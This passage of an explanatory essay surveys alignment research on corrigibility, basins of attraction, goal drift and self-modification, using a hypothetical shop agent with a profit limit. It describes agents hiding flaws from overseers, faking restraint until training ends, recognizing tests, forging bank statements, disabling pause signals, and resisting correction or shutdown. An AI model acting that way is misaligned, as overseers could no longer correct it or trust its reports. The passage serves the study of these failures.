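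Christiano concedes that an agent still could not recover from some small changes to its mind, so designers have to make sure that it can recover from the likely ones. He also accepts that corrigible reasoning learned from examples may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an agent will be reliably corrigible just because it tries to satisfy people's preferences. Suppose the agent gives happiness too much weight among those preferences. The overseer would want to know about this flaw. But correcting it might leave people less happy, which the agent would count as a loss, so the agent has a reason not to report it.

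In 2024 Harms proposed making corrigibility the agent's only top-level goal, a strategy he calls Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). The agent would aim to empower its *principal*, the person or group it answers to, and to help the principal fix the agent's flaws. Harms told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that other approaches treat corrigibility as a constraint on another goal, such as making the world good, and that this other goal gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown.

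A shop agent built with CAST would treat its limit, a target of $1 million in earnings, as one of the developer's current instructions. It would not want $1 million for its own sake. An agent that wants both to earn $1 million and to accept correction has two goals that can conflict, for example when the developer lowers the target to $500,000.

Harms pictures goals as places on a map, where a slope means that an agent with that goal tends to change it. Most of the map is flat, meaning that agents there tend to keep their goals. For example, an agent that cares 60% about paperclips and 40% about staples might make only paperclips, but it would keep its desire for staples in case they became easier to get. The ground around corrigibility slopes toward it, because a mostly corrigible agent lets its principal make it more corrigible. Developers could therefore train a roughly corrigible agent,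 expose it gradually to unfamiliar tasks, look for the smallest signs that it resists correction, and retrain it, eventually with its help.

Training an agent to be competent may also make it less corrigible. A competent agent learns to protect itself from damage, and even a corrigible one should take shelter from an electromagnetic pulse that would fry its circuits. But the agent might extend this lesson to changes that its principal wants to make, and resist them. Harms called this perhaps the best counterargument he knew, and in 2024 he knew of no published experiment that demonstrated the effect. He also told Wiblin that essentially nobody had followed up on CAST with benchmarks, training runs or papers.

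Harms became more pessimistic about the basin in 2025. An agent that behaves almost like a perfectly corrigible one can still be built very differently from it. If neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, the last improvement would require a new kind of system, and such a large change could move the agent out of the basin. He still considers corrigibility a more promising target than human values as a whole.

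### A bounded agent has nobody to ask

Limited goals and corrigibility often appear together in proposed designs. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky describes principles of corrigibility as the kind one would build into a "Bounded Thing" that carries out a single task without destroying the world. But the basin argument requires an agent to track an outside party's wishes, which a merely bounded agent doesn't do. A corrigible shop agent that is wrong about its target still tries to learn the developer's target. If a bounded agent's target drifts from $1 million to $1.2 million, it has no reason to return to the old target, so there is no basin around $1 million on Harms's map.

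A bound can also disappear when an agent builds a successor, even if the agent's own goal stays the same. *Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility* (2026) describes an agent whose goal covers only today and who can build one of two successors. One makes ten paperclips today and then shuts down, and the other makes ten paperclips a day forever. Both satisfy the agent's goal equally well, and the agent might even favor the one that runs forever because its program is simpler.

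The post distinguishes this kind of *boundedness* from a reflectively stable limit, which the agent insists on passing to its successors, and from *deep corrigibility*, where the agent acts as if it is incomplete and may need correction. If a deeply corrigible agent finds code that would make it fill the universe with paperclips, it repairs the code or shuts down. It does the same with code that would make it build a diverse and thriving utopia, because nobody asked it to. A deeply corrigible shop agent on course to earn $3 million would treat the extra $2 million as a fault, even if the developer would be pleased with it.

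A developer could make a bounded agent partly corrigible about its limit by training it to want what the original instruction meant, rather than to want $1 million. If the agent misread the instruction, it would still have a reason to look for its mistake.

A limit that depends on the developer's wishes lasts only as long as the developer wants it. A developer whose agent easily reaches a target of one million may raise it to ten million, and a corrigible agent would go along. Wei Dai raises a more general version of this problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). Ideology, advisers who only tell overseers what they already believe, or inexperience with powerful new technology may distort overseers' values. Corrigibility won't repair those values, so Dai argues that human values would need a basin of attraction too. But if they have one, developers could also aim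 an AI at human values directly, which removes part of corrigibility's advantage. One commenter guessed that the basin is thin in some directions and thick in others, so that people who reason carefully could stay inside it. The problem is milder for a narrow limit, because the developer only has to remember why the limit was there.

Limited ambition may even make self-correction less likely. An agent designed to avoid the pink-car painter's endless checking might check its own limits only once, because it is also meant to save effort.

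### What self-monitoring requires

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, questioned in 2020 whether even a fully corrigible agent would stay that way. He contrasts this with a network learning to predict text, whose stability is easy to explain. Each wrong prediction changes the network's weights to make that error less likely, so training counters errors in every direction, whatever the network's size. Byrnes would likewise accept that an agent would stay corrigible if someone had a perfect "corrigibility-meter" and trained the agent whenever the reading fell.

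Nobody has a way to measure corrigibility, because it depends on motives, and a corrigible agent and a deceptive one can take the same actions for different reasons. Writing a formula for it is also hard. Harms proposed one that measured the principal's power as the difference between two expected values. He later realized that he was subtracting the expected value of the normal case, in which people's actions reflect their real values. An agent could therefore raise its score by making the normal case terrible, and by his own account the formula rewarded it for ruining the universe.

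Without a meter, the agent has to monitor itself, and Byrnes thinks this works only if the agent

1. understands what corrigibility is,
2. wants to be corrigible, and
3. understands itself well enough to keep itself corrigible.

Learning, reflection and further training keep changing the agent. Its monitoring might miss some of these changes, and others might make the monitoring worse. A change could also weaken the agent's desire to be corrigible or distort its idea of what corrigibility means, and a single change might do all of this. For example, a shop agent might check its spending every month but never check the notes in which it defines spending. It might shorten the check to save time, or come to see the budget as a formality. Its understanding of the budget might also drift from what the developer meant, so that it carefully checks its spending against the wrong limit.

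Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that a long list of possible failures doesn't make failure likely. A single proof can show that one plus one isn't three, four, or any other wrong answer. Similarly, if the agent notices and undoes drift in general, that covers every direction in which it might drift. A third participant, Vaniver, replied that some claims need a separate check for each case. For example, "I am the only person who uses this name" becomes less plausible the more people there are. Vaniver thought neural networks were closer to this example, because changing different weights has different effects. Byrnes said his list was a way of shifting the burden of proof. One reason might cover every case, but then someone should say what it is.

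Shah also asked why the same reasoning doesn't show that AI will never become powerful. Byrnes answered that developers can measure something like power, such as how much money an agent earns, and train for it. Developers can also measure whether an agent keeps within some of its limits. A bank statement shows whether the shop has earned more than $1 million or spent more than $100,000, so the developer can correct drift in those amounts without relying on the agent's self-knowledge. But the statement doesn't show whether forty storefronts are one shop, or whether the agent stopped because it accepts the limit or because it expected an audit.

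### The supervisor's friend

Byrnes illustrates drift with a story about an AI that sincerely tries to do what its supervisor wants. It studies psychology to serve her better and realizes how much she loves her best friend. Then it reads a book arguing that when she empathizes with her friend, a little shadow of the friend exists in her brain. Because the AI tends to adopt its supervisor's attitudes, it begins to care about the friend too. It starts to worry that the supervisor might someday try to hurt her friend, and it decides that it would disobey her in that case. The AI is then no longer corrigible, even though the case will probably never arise.

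Shah thought the AI's mistake was a false belief that the supervisor's feelings for her friend would never change. False beliefs can make an AI fail at any goal. An AI that wants to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, change itself to enjoy working, and end up working constantly for no pay. Shah therefore saw no special reason to be pessimistic about corrigibility.

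Byrnes agreed that the problem is general, but he thought the AI's goals had shifted because an old instinct combined with new knowledge, not because of a false belief. If the AI had been sure that the supervisor would always love her friend, it would have had no need for an exception. He added that the basin of corrigibility is supposed to solve drift, so pointing out that every other goal drifts too doesn't defend it. Byrnes admitted that his story is made up and anthropomorphic, and said the same of the argument for the basin. The story shows how an agent could lose its corrigibility while trying to be helpful, but not how often this would happen.

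A limit on a shop could fail the same way. Suppose the agent learns that its developer is fond of a small supplier who would go bankrupt without the shop's orders. It might decide to close the shop at $1 million unless closing would ruin the supplier.

An agent that wants to keep its goals might try to foresee such shifts, but Byrnes points out that it can't know what it will think until it has thought it. By then its goals may have changed, and it won't want to change them back. Byrnes himself cares about reducing suffering and wants to still care about it in ten years. He says that even with full access to the workings of his brain, he could guarantee this only by learning nothing new in that time. Avoiding nihilist books would only slow the drift.

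Shah sees keeping goals stable as a skill that improves with intelligence. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain might press one, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. Byrnes replied that an agent might still become dangerous before it learns this skill.

Some of Byrnes's suggested remedies don't depend on the agent's judgment after its goals have shifted. One is a monitor that never changes, such as a stored copy of his 2020 self that he wakes from time to time to see what he has become and reverse any change it considers harmful. The shop's developer could similarly freeze a copy of the agent on opening day and have it review the current agent's notes every month. The copy would probably object to the exception for the supplier. It might not understand the options and guarantees the agent has since learned to trade, and would have to ask the developer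 about them. Byrnes also hopes for a design simple enough that someone could prove it preserves its goals. He returned to Christiano's idea in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), written for readers who doubt the training methods Christiano proposed.

### Keeping a limit and completing one

Vaniver pointed out that the basin argument contains two claims. Corrigibility is a *stable attractor* if a corrigible agent stays corrigible by noticing and fixing its own errors. The basin is *broad* if a partly corrigible agent helps people make it fully corrigible. Shah accepted that corrigibility is stable. Byrnes doubted even this, at least until someone works out how an agent can keep its goals while it learns.

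Shah also thought the basin was fairly broad. He expected an intelligent agent with a 95% correct definition of corrigibility to help people reach 100%. He argued that the number of ways to go wrong matters less when the agent chooses the changes itself. Similarly, most ways of handling a drinking glass would break it, but most glasses in people's homes are intact because people choose to handle them carefully.

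In reply, Byrnes described an agent that always does what its supervisor wants unless that would drive Amazonian frogs to extinction. He wondered whether to call this agent more than 99.9% corrigible, because the frogs will almost never come up, or 0% corrigible, because it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. He agreed that Shah's claim would be true under some definition of "95% corrigible", and thought that finding that definition would be very useful.

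The same two questions apply to a basin of restraint. A shop agent that aims for $1.1 million by mistake is easy to fix if it defers to the developer about the number. An agent that protects the supplier is harder to fix, even if the exception would never change what it does. Whether an agent will help correct an error therefore depends less on the size of the error than on whether the agent would lose something it cares about.

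### What the agent must know first

Roger Dearnaley tries to work out how much an agent has to know before it would correct itself in *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024). His target is alignment with human values in general, which is much more demanding than one limit. He lists three core requirements:

- The agent is willing to change how it ranks outcomes, and stays willing after each change.
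- The changes aim at what people want, which means the agent must understand that people want it aligned and must care about this.
- Repeated changes make progress overall and never take the agent out of the basin. Dearnaley compares this to a large scientific research project, which the agent and the people must be capable of carrying out together.

An agent that is willing to change still faces a logical problem. Let U be its current way of ranking outcomes and U′ a proposed replacement. If the agent uses U to judge the switch, it will always refuse, because U′ would sometimes choose options that U ranks lower. It will always accept if it uses U′ instead, so neither method can determine which ranking is better. The agent has to recognize this and weigh the evidence about which ranking is closer to what its makers would want.

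A drifted shop agent would face the same problem. If it thought its budget limited only the amount outstanding at any one time, a stricter reading would seem pointless. It would have to set its own reading aside and look at what the developer wrote about the budget to discover its mistake.

Dearnaley breaks the reasoning into 23 steps and lists the background knowledge each step requires, from fields that include probability, engineering, evolutionary theory, psychology and AI safety. The agent must understand that it is fallible, that people built it for a purpose, and that those people were fallible too. As one of the first AIs of its kind, it should expect to have design flaws. It must also see that a bad update could be catastrophic, which is a reason to accept an emergency shutdown. It must make sure that each new version of itself still understands the whole argument, because a version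 that didn't would stop improving.

Dearnaley asked OpenAI's GPT-4 about a few of the less obvious steps, and it got most of them right. It missed that U always rejects the change and U′ always approves it. He guessed that GPT-4 was close to the basin but perhaps not in it, and he thought it was too unreliable to work through all 23 steps. Current models are far more capable, so his informal test is weak evidence about them.

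A narrow limit requires much less knowledge. The shop agent can ask what the developer meant by "one shop" without a theory of human values. But it must still know that it could be wrong, that its current reading will always look right when judged by that same reading, and that its successors need to know this too.

An agent needs the right motive as well as knowledge to repair its own limits. Dearnaley thinks the edge of the basin depends on self-interest, which an AI can pick up from human writing. A very self-interested AI might follow all 23 steps of the argument, agree that it is a mistake, and still decide to stay as it is. A less self-interested AI would accept the correction, and the tipping point lies somewhere between the two.

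A commenter objected that "purpose" can mean either why people built something or what the thing itself aims for. An AI that notices a difference between the two might just think its makers were unlucky. Dearnaley agreed that the hard part is getting an AI to act on its makers' purpose. His requirements explain how an agent with nearly the right motive could improve, but not how it would get that motive.

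### A ship tested on a lake

Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who argued against CAST in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, has a different objection to the basin. He argues that even if an almost corrigible agent lets people fix it, they may not know what to fix. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he describes repair as a loop in which engineers notice a fault, understand it and design a remedy. The loop continues only while there are visible faults, and he expects engineers to fix these quickly and be left with faults that appear only when conditions change.

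Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship that the builders can test only on a lake. They can fix the problems they find there, such as leaks, excess drag and bad reactions to certain loads. But they must also promise the customer that the ship will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, which no lake test can show. They have to estimate the worst stress from waves, calculate how strong each part must be, and test the parts one by one, while allowing for salt, sea life, minor collisions and human error. Careful builders can succeed, but they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

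An AI's limits might face a severe test after it has helped run ten large research projects, learned a great deal, thought hard about its own motives, and made improvements to itself that engineers approved. Machine learning makes the problem worse, according to Gillen, because the easiest remedy is to train the AI against whatever bad behavior people notice. That training removes the behavior but may leave its cause in place, with less evidence that it exists.

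He uses human psychology to show what kinds of faults could stay hidden. People may not discover a desire until they can act on it. They may behave well out of habit and drop the habit once they examine it. Someone who behaves well by imagining a mentor's approval may learn the mentor's blind spots, or stop consulting the mentor once they know more. Similarly, a shop agent might never have wanted a second shop because it couldn't have run one. It might keep to its budget out of habit, or realize that its developer doesn't understand supplier credit.

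Gillen expects only limited help from the agent. It may notice some problems by introspection, but like the researchers, it would mostly be guessing about the effects of future changes. He considers two ways to keep the loop going. Developers could lead the agent through the changes slowly, testing and retraining it throughout, but a capable agent may recognize the tests and pass them. They could also read its written reasoning, but this won't reveal a fault the agent hasn't discovered yet.

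Gillen concedes that work of this kind improves the odds a little. But he has tried several times to list the faults that could pass every available test, and he concludes that this route to advanced AI is almost certain to fail. That conclusion is much less well supported than the ship comparison, because it rests on what he calls gut-level estimates, which he admits could be biased. He persuaded Harms, who now expects researchers to run out of visible faults long before an agent is robustly corrigible, unless they develop a much better theory of how minds work.

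### Reporting faults as conditions change

A commenter asked Gillen why an agent couldn't alert its developers as the change begins, when it could notice that something is wrong and still want their help. Before the change, the agent can only guess at its faults, and afterward it may no longer want to fix them.

Gillen accepted that this could happen, but expected most shifts to be too sudden, because people who realize they don't endorse a habit usually realize it all at once. The commenter answered that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religion usually do so in stages. Gillen agreed that the comparison was decent. By that comparison, developers are like a pastor who tries to catch a believer's doubts early, which sometimes works. But Gillen thought an AI that can modify itself would drop unwanted habits faster than people do.

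This is probably the most useful reply for a limited goal, because the developer can decide in advance what the agent should report. For example, the developer could instruct an agent that runs a shop to report any new way of paying before using it. The agent would only need to recognize that it had never used supplier credit before, not that its goals were shifting.

Dearnaley replied that the loop will keep going, because a more capable AI can do more of the work of finding and fixing faults. Gillen answered that an AI will fix whatever it regards as a fault, but that the important faults are in traits an agent prefers to keep as they are.

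They also disagreed about agents that defer to people only because they are unsure what people want. Gillen expects such an agent to stop deferring once it has learned enough. Dearnaley thinks a good reasoner would always stay open to surprise. If people urgently tried to shut it down after its theory of human wishes had put the chance of this at one in a billion, it should conclude that the theory is missing something. This safeguard works only if people object, and a shop developer who never hears about the supplier credit won't object to it.

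Another reply takes the ship example literally. Engineers can find out how the bolts will hold after ten years by scratching the paint, soaking the joints in warm seawater until they have rusted as much as they would in a decade, and then measuring their strength. This might take a month. The shop's developer could likewise run the agent through ten simulated years of trading in a week, let its notes pile up, and check whether it still counts credit toward the budget. This would be a good way to find slow drift, but it would work less well if the agent realized it was in a simulation, or if the important changes came from something other than trading.

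A limited goal can also keep an agent closer to the conditions it was tested in. In Gillen's example, the agent meets untested conditions after ten research projects and many rounds of self-improvement, and a shop agent that stops at $1 million may never do any of that. As long as its limit holds, it will mostly meet conditions like those in its tests, and many hidden faults will never matter. A capability jump could take away this advantage by giving the agent options that nobody had tested, even if it had never tried to expand beyond its one shop.

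## Which ability must arrive first

Whether an agent keeps its limit through a sharp jump in capability, known as a sharp left turn, may depend on how well it understands its own goals when the jump begins. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, and several colleagues proposed a plan based on this idea in 2022. Developers would first find a model with good goals, and the model would then preserve those goals through the jump with some help from people. The plan could succeed even if most alignment techniques stopped working during the jump, because the model itself would work to keep its goals intact.

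### Good goals before self-knowledge

The plan requires the model to acquire good goals first, then gain situational awareness, and jump in capability only after that. The model needs to pursue those goals only about as consistently as people pursue theirs. Krakovna and colleagues use "situational awareness" for whatever enables a model to reason about its own goals, so their term includes much of reflective capacity. A commenter objected that knowing one is in training and knowing one's own goals are different abilities.

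A model that becomes aware of its situation while it still has bad goals may fake restraint until training ends. Developers would therefore keep checking the model during training and follow a decision tree:

- If the model has situational awareness but doesn't yet pursue goals, start again with a new model.
- If it pursues bad goals or shows early signs of deception, start again.
- If a capability jump is coming and the model's goals aren't good, start again.
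- If it pursues good goals but lacks situational awareness, train it to have that awareness.

Each rule requires a measurement that developers may not be able to make. They would have to find out what the model believes about itself, read its goals from its internal workings, and predict jumps in capability. Krakovna and colleagues point out that interpretability tools mostly reveal low-level details, such as how a network stores simple facts. Developers might forecast a jump without knowing when it will come, and the forecast wouldn't show whether the model is aligned, so a cautious developer might discard good models. There may also be far more deceptive models than good ones, and few companies would want to pay for repeated restarts.

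A second commenter doubted that good goals could come before situational awareness, because a model can't aim for human flourishing until it understands what humans and flourishing are, and by then it may also understand its own training. This problem is smaller when the limit on a goal is an amount. A model could learn "Stop at $1 million" early, since it requires understanding little more than arithmetic and bank balances. "Run only one shop" requires a better grasp of business, so the agent might not have a definite version of that limit until it knows a good deal about the world.

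The same commenter suggested that even a bot built to make money by trading could be safe if it noticed that money was only a stand-in for what people want. Someone else replied that the bot would still have to choose between the money and people's wishes, and its training rewarded it for making money.

### Predicting a change in one's own goals

The plan requires finding a good model that will also try to keep its goals and be able to do so. The usual reason to expect it to try is that an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if its later versions share them. To succeed, it must be able to reflect on its goals before its capabilities generalize. If all its abilities arrive together, it can't reflect on its goals until the jump in capabilities has begun, so it can't prepare.

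Krakovna and colleagues think some reflection will probably come first, because predicting how your goals could change is easier than achieving those goals. Many people can tell that a trip to Las Vegas might make them gamblers, even if they aren't especially good at planning or understanding the world. The language models of 2022 could also talk about their goals when prompted, although they planned poorly.

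The gambler shows that an agent can foresee a change without being powerful, but this is an easy case, because people know the risk of Las Vegas from others who have lost their savings there. An agent approaching a new way of thinking has no such stories. It may know that its goals could change, but not which ones or how. The language models are weak evidence too, since a model can repeat what people have written about goals without being able to detect its own.

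The apparent survival of human values offers some support. But as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, people may have kept valuing friendship and status because these stayed useful, not because anyone protected them. A commenter on *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* added that humans keep their values as well as they do partly because they can't edit their own source code or add brain tissue. An AI may be able to edit its own code and add computing capacity.

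A model that expects a jump in capability to damage its goals could avoid the jump, for example by not adopting new internal algorithms or ways of thinking. Paul Christiano considered a model that designs its own new methods of thinking. If its goals are good so far, it will try to choose methods that keep them good, but it could fail, just as people who want a flourishing world might build an AI that ruins it. The jump might also come from a search process inside the model. Developers can't correct that process directly, so training would have to teach the model to align it.

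Krakovna and colleagues describe three ways a model with good goals could fail to preserve them:

1. *It is bad at introspection* and misses subtle changes. A shop agent might not notice that "spending" no longer includes credit from suppliers.
2. *It is bad at planning* and doesn't foresee where a modification will lead. The agent might adopt a better method of forecasting sales without realizing that the method treats every ceiling as a mistake in the data. The worst case is a model that turns into an expected utility maximizer, because even a small error in its goals could then matter a great deal.
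3. *It doesn't understand deeply enough what people want.* A rough idea may be good enough before the jump and not afterward.

People might also fail to tell whether the model had learned to align its internal search, or fail to communicate with it well enough to help. A narrow limit makes the third failure less likely but does little to prevent the other two.

### Keeping the wrong goal

One commenter thought the plan overlooked the main danger, which is that the model keeps its old goals, but doing what people wanted was never the best way to achieve them, and this shows once the model is powerful. Krakovna replied that she counts applying goals correctly in new conditions as part of preserving them, and agreed that this is a serious challenge. She expected a model that truly wanted to be helpful to ask for feedback when its concepts changed. She also granted that the plan depends heavily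 on the assumption that the model starts with good goals. The commenter concluded that the jump in capability then matters less for deciding what to do, because people would have to do most of their work before it.

If a shop agent was meant to have a limited goal but learned to earn as much as possible, the ability to reflect on its goals would make things worse, because the agent would correctly identify the goal it had learned and protect it. Having that ability early helps against goal drift and unwise successors, but developers need to test whether the goal is limited before the agent starts defending it.

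*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* even calls the jump good news, because developers would then have to align only an agent slightly more capable than people. This helps only if they get the goal right the first time.

### When a rational agent keeps its goal

Reflection makes an agent protect its goal only under certain conditions, which Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts on the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can choose any policy or utility function. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 per step, and it values utility one step later only γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1.

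The result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, so its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to give itself such a function. The program then stops trying to win at chess, and may act only to prevent anyone from changing the function back. A hedonistic shop agent would change its target to one it had already met.

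An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would always choose its actions. It therefore gives the same score to keeping that policy and to replacing it with a terrible one, and may switch to the terrible one by accident.

A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and also predicts what its modified self would do. If its first policy π₁ is optimal, every later policy πₜ is just as good by the original standard:

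Q₁(h, πₜ) = Q₁(h, π₁).

Here h is what has happened so far, and Q₁ is the expected discounted utility, measured by the original utility function, of letting the policy choose the next action. The proof applies the same argument at each step. A successor policy that would do worse in some possible next situation has a lower expected value, so an optimal agent won't choose it. Each policy therefore chooses a successor that is equally good.

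The theorem assumes that the agent always makes the best choice and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs and utility don't depend on which modifications it has made. The agent may still tamper with its inputs. For example, a shop agent might forge its bank statement while leaving its goal untouched. If the original utility function is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix it. The proof doesn't cover a satisficer, because it may accept a successor that is worse than the best one.

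### How a small error can grow

Real agents don't always make the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens to the theorem if an agent falls slightly short. Their ε-optimizer starts with a choice whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best available. By step t, the value it can expect to lose from then on, compared with its original policy, is at most

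min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ)).

The first term comes from discounting. From the first step, a loss of δ at step t is discounted to only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent may accept a plan that leads to this loss as long as the discounted loss is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as ε / γ^(t−1). The second term is the most any agent could earn, so the loss can't exceed it.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The agent can earn at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so its first choice is within 0.1% of the maximum. The bound on its loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 from step 67. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that does lose the full 10, by appointing a chain of successors that act perfectly for 66 steps and then take the worst possible action forever. Discounted to the first step, that loss is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is less than 0.01.

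If each step were a day, a shop agent like this would behave well for about two months. A more patient agent would behave well for longer. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the disaster can't begin until after step 917.

Other errors don't grow this way. An agent that optimizes perfectly but whose utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step loses at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. If its utility function is right but its predictions are off by 0.01, it loses at most about 1.65. But the 0.2 limit holds only if the error in the utility function is small in every situation, including ones the agent has never met. An untested bound doesn't meet this condition, because the error may be large above $1 million.

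These results are a problem for limiting an agent's ambition, because an agent that saves effort by accepting any plan within ε of the best is an ε-optimizer by design. If it accepts plans that are worse by up to 1 instead of 0.01, the disaster can begin after 22 steps. A stopping point helps. With ε = 0.01, the bound at step 30 is still only about 0.2, so an agent that reliably stopped by then would never reach the dangerous part.

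The bound describes the worst case, and nothing suggests that a typical agent would come near it. The model also lets the agent modify itself without restriction and leaves out any correction by people. It does suggest restoring the original policy as a repair. If that policy is still within ε of the best, restoring it loses at most ε, which is another reason to keep a frozen copy of the agent from its first day. Knowing that it makes errors may not help the agent much, because its reasoning about those errors is subject to the same ε.

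Neither theorem is about language models. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes both as conditional results for idealized agents. It treats as an open question whether goals persist when systems based on language models revise their own methods of improvement over many updates.

### If reflection arrives first

A shop agent that wants to keep within its limits might suddenly become capable of running a marketplace with thousands of sellers. Its chance of staying within those limits depends on whether it could already reflect on its goals before the jump in capability.

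If it can, the agent might compare its notes with the developer's original instruction before the jump and find that they treat credit differently. It can also foresee that running a marketplace would force it to decide what "one shop" means, although it can't know what it would decide.

This agent is in a good position to decline the jump. Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have strong reasons not to, since an improved AI threatens its original in the same way that a superhuman AI threatens people. He told the Lawfare podcast that self-improvement is less dangerous than the standard story suggests if the ability to see this risk comes first. Limited ambition strengthens his argument. An agent that wants unlimited profit gives up a great deal by staying weak, but an agent already on course for $1 million gives up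 very little. (If it were stuck at $300,000, it would be more tempted.)

One objection is that some improvements, such as faster processors, may not threaten an agent's goals, so it would accept them and become more powerful anyway. An agent with a simple goal may also find it easier to verify that a successor shares it. And the agent often doesn't get to choose, because its developer decides whether to train a stronger version. Salib himself doubts that an AI could predict a change in its values just before it happened, unless it had solved interpretability and could monitor the relevant parts of itself.

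An agent that accepts some changes also needs a way to tell the safe ones from the rest. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated checker that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and outputting 1 would be an improvement. A proposed replacement could run the checker on itself, then output 0 if the checker approves it and 1 if the checker rejects it, so either answer would be wrong.

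A checker can still avoid every bad approval by rejecting all changes, or by accepting only those that come with a proof. Either policy means missing many real improvements, which is a drawback for an agent with open-ended ambitions but acceptable for one that needs no more power.

A checker with a time limit avoids the paradox but can approve updates that gradually make a program worse. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves 100 tasks, all too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update lets the program solve one task in time but leaves it unable to solve another. After 50 updates it scores 50 but solves only 50 tasks, down from 100. The researchers recommend running a longer test from time to time.

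People can go wrong in a similar way when each change is small. In the "Murder Gandhi" thought experiment, a pacifist would refuse a pill that turned him into a killer, but he accepts money to take one that makes him 1% more willing to kill. After taking it, he minds the next pill slightly less. To avoid this, the shop agent would have to compare each proposed version with its first version as well as its current one.

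Reflection carries its own risk, because an agent that traces each task back to the goal it serves may eventually ask what the developer's instruction serves. It might decide that the limit was a precaution for a beginner, and that it is no longer one. The developer would therefore have to answer the agent's questions about what the limit means, take its refusals seriously, and test the limit above $1 million beforehand.

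### If both arrive together

If the shop agent gains the ability to examine its goals in the same jump that makes it more powerful, it notices nothing in advance. After the jump, it may have no reliable record of what its goals were, because it wrote its notes when it couldn't tell a goal from a habit. If the jump has already changed its idea of "one shop", the new idea will seem to be the one it always had.

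An agent can't decline a jump in capability, because it doesn't understand what it would be declining until the jump is under way. It could then stop using its new abilities until the developer has examined them. Whether it wants to do so depends on its goal at that time, since a realistic agent protects its present goal rather than an earlier one.

*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* is most optimistic about very fast jumps in capability. An AI that escaped further training at once, and then did a billion years' worth of thinking in an hour, could fix its own flaws. An AI that improved more slowly might let training alter its goal slightly, lose control of helpers it had started, or impulsively build a stronger successor. The essay considers taking the AI out of training once the jump begins, so that training can't keep changing its goal, but notes that letting it improve itself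 from there would be risky.

Stopping both the training and the trading would be safer for a shop agent. The developer would need a dated statement of the limit, stored where the agent can't edit it, and a pause that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, perhaps whenever weekly earnings rise tenfold. How quickly the developer must act depends on how fast capability is growing.

### If power arrives first

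If an agent gains power before it can keep its goals limited, it can monitor its results but not its goals. It can check its bank balance and count the orders it has shipped, but it can't tell that "spending" has changed meaning since March. It therefore lacks the self-understanding that Byrnes considers necessary for an agent to keep itself corrigible.

This is close to what Everitt and colleagues call an ignorant agent. It doesn't see that the jump could change its goal, so it has no reason to decline. It may still stop at $1 million, since greater capability alone doesn't change a goal, but if the goal does change, nothing inside the agent will restore it.

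The developer then has to notice the drift, work out the correction and get the agent to accept it. The agent could resist even without much reflective capacity, because it only has to learn that corrections lead to fewer sales. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes a way to remove this incentive. Suppose the developer can pause the shop to correct the agent. Under the agent's original goal, trading while ignoring pauses is worth 10, disabling the pause signal before trading is worth 9, and trading while obeying pauses is worth 6. If the developer only forbids ignoring pauses, the agent will disable the signal.

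Hudson's method scores every action as if the agent were going to ignore pauses, then adds a small bonus for obeying them. Trading and obeying now scores 10 plus the bonus, while disabling the signal scores at most 9 plus the bonus. The agent considers only the score of its next action, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that doesn't include preserving itself, and that it needn't make the agent perform worse. However, the method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking corrections when it can do so without lowering its score. Someone also has to notice that a correction is needed and send it.

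The correction may not spread far enough either. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes how changes that raise an agent's utility can conflict with the conditions it needs to learn reliably. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to safety training. If an agent can keep expanding the range of models it might become, a finite number of corrections may no longer determine how it behaves in new cases. A developer could correct the shop agent's use of supplier credit twenty times, and the agent might learn a rule that doesn't extend to leasing. A cap on how far the agent can expand itself would preserve the guarantee of reliable learning, but the developer has to set it before the agent's capability jumps.

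Reflective capacity may still develop a few months later, but the agent will then examine and protect whatever goal it has by that time.

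## Whether continuous progress removes the problem

An agent that gains power months before it can examine its goals is in less danger if its power grows in small steps. At each step it would be only slightly stronger than when somebody last checked its limits. Paul Christiano made a well-known case that AI will progress this way, giving people time to fix what goes wrong.

### Failures small enough to learn from

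Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world a great deal. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile six months earlier for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could merely transform it. He therefore forecasts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

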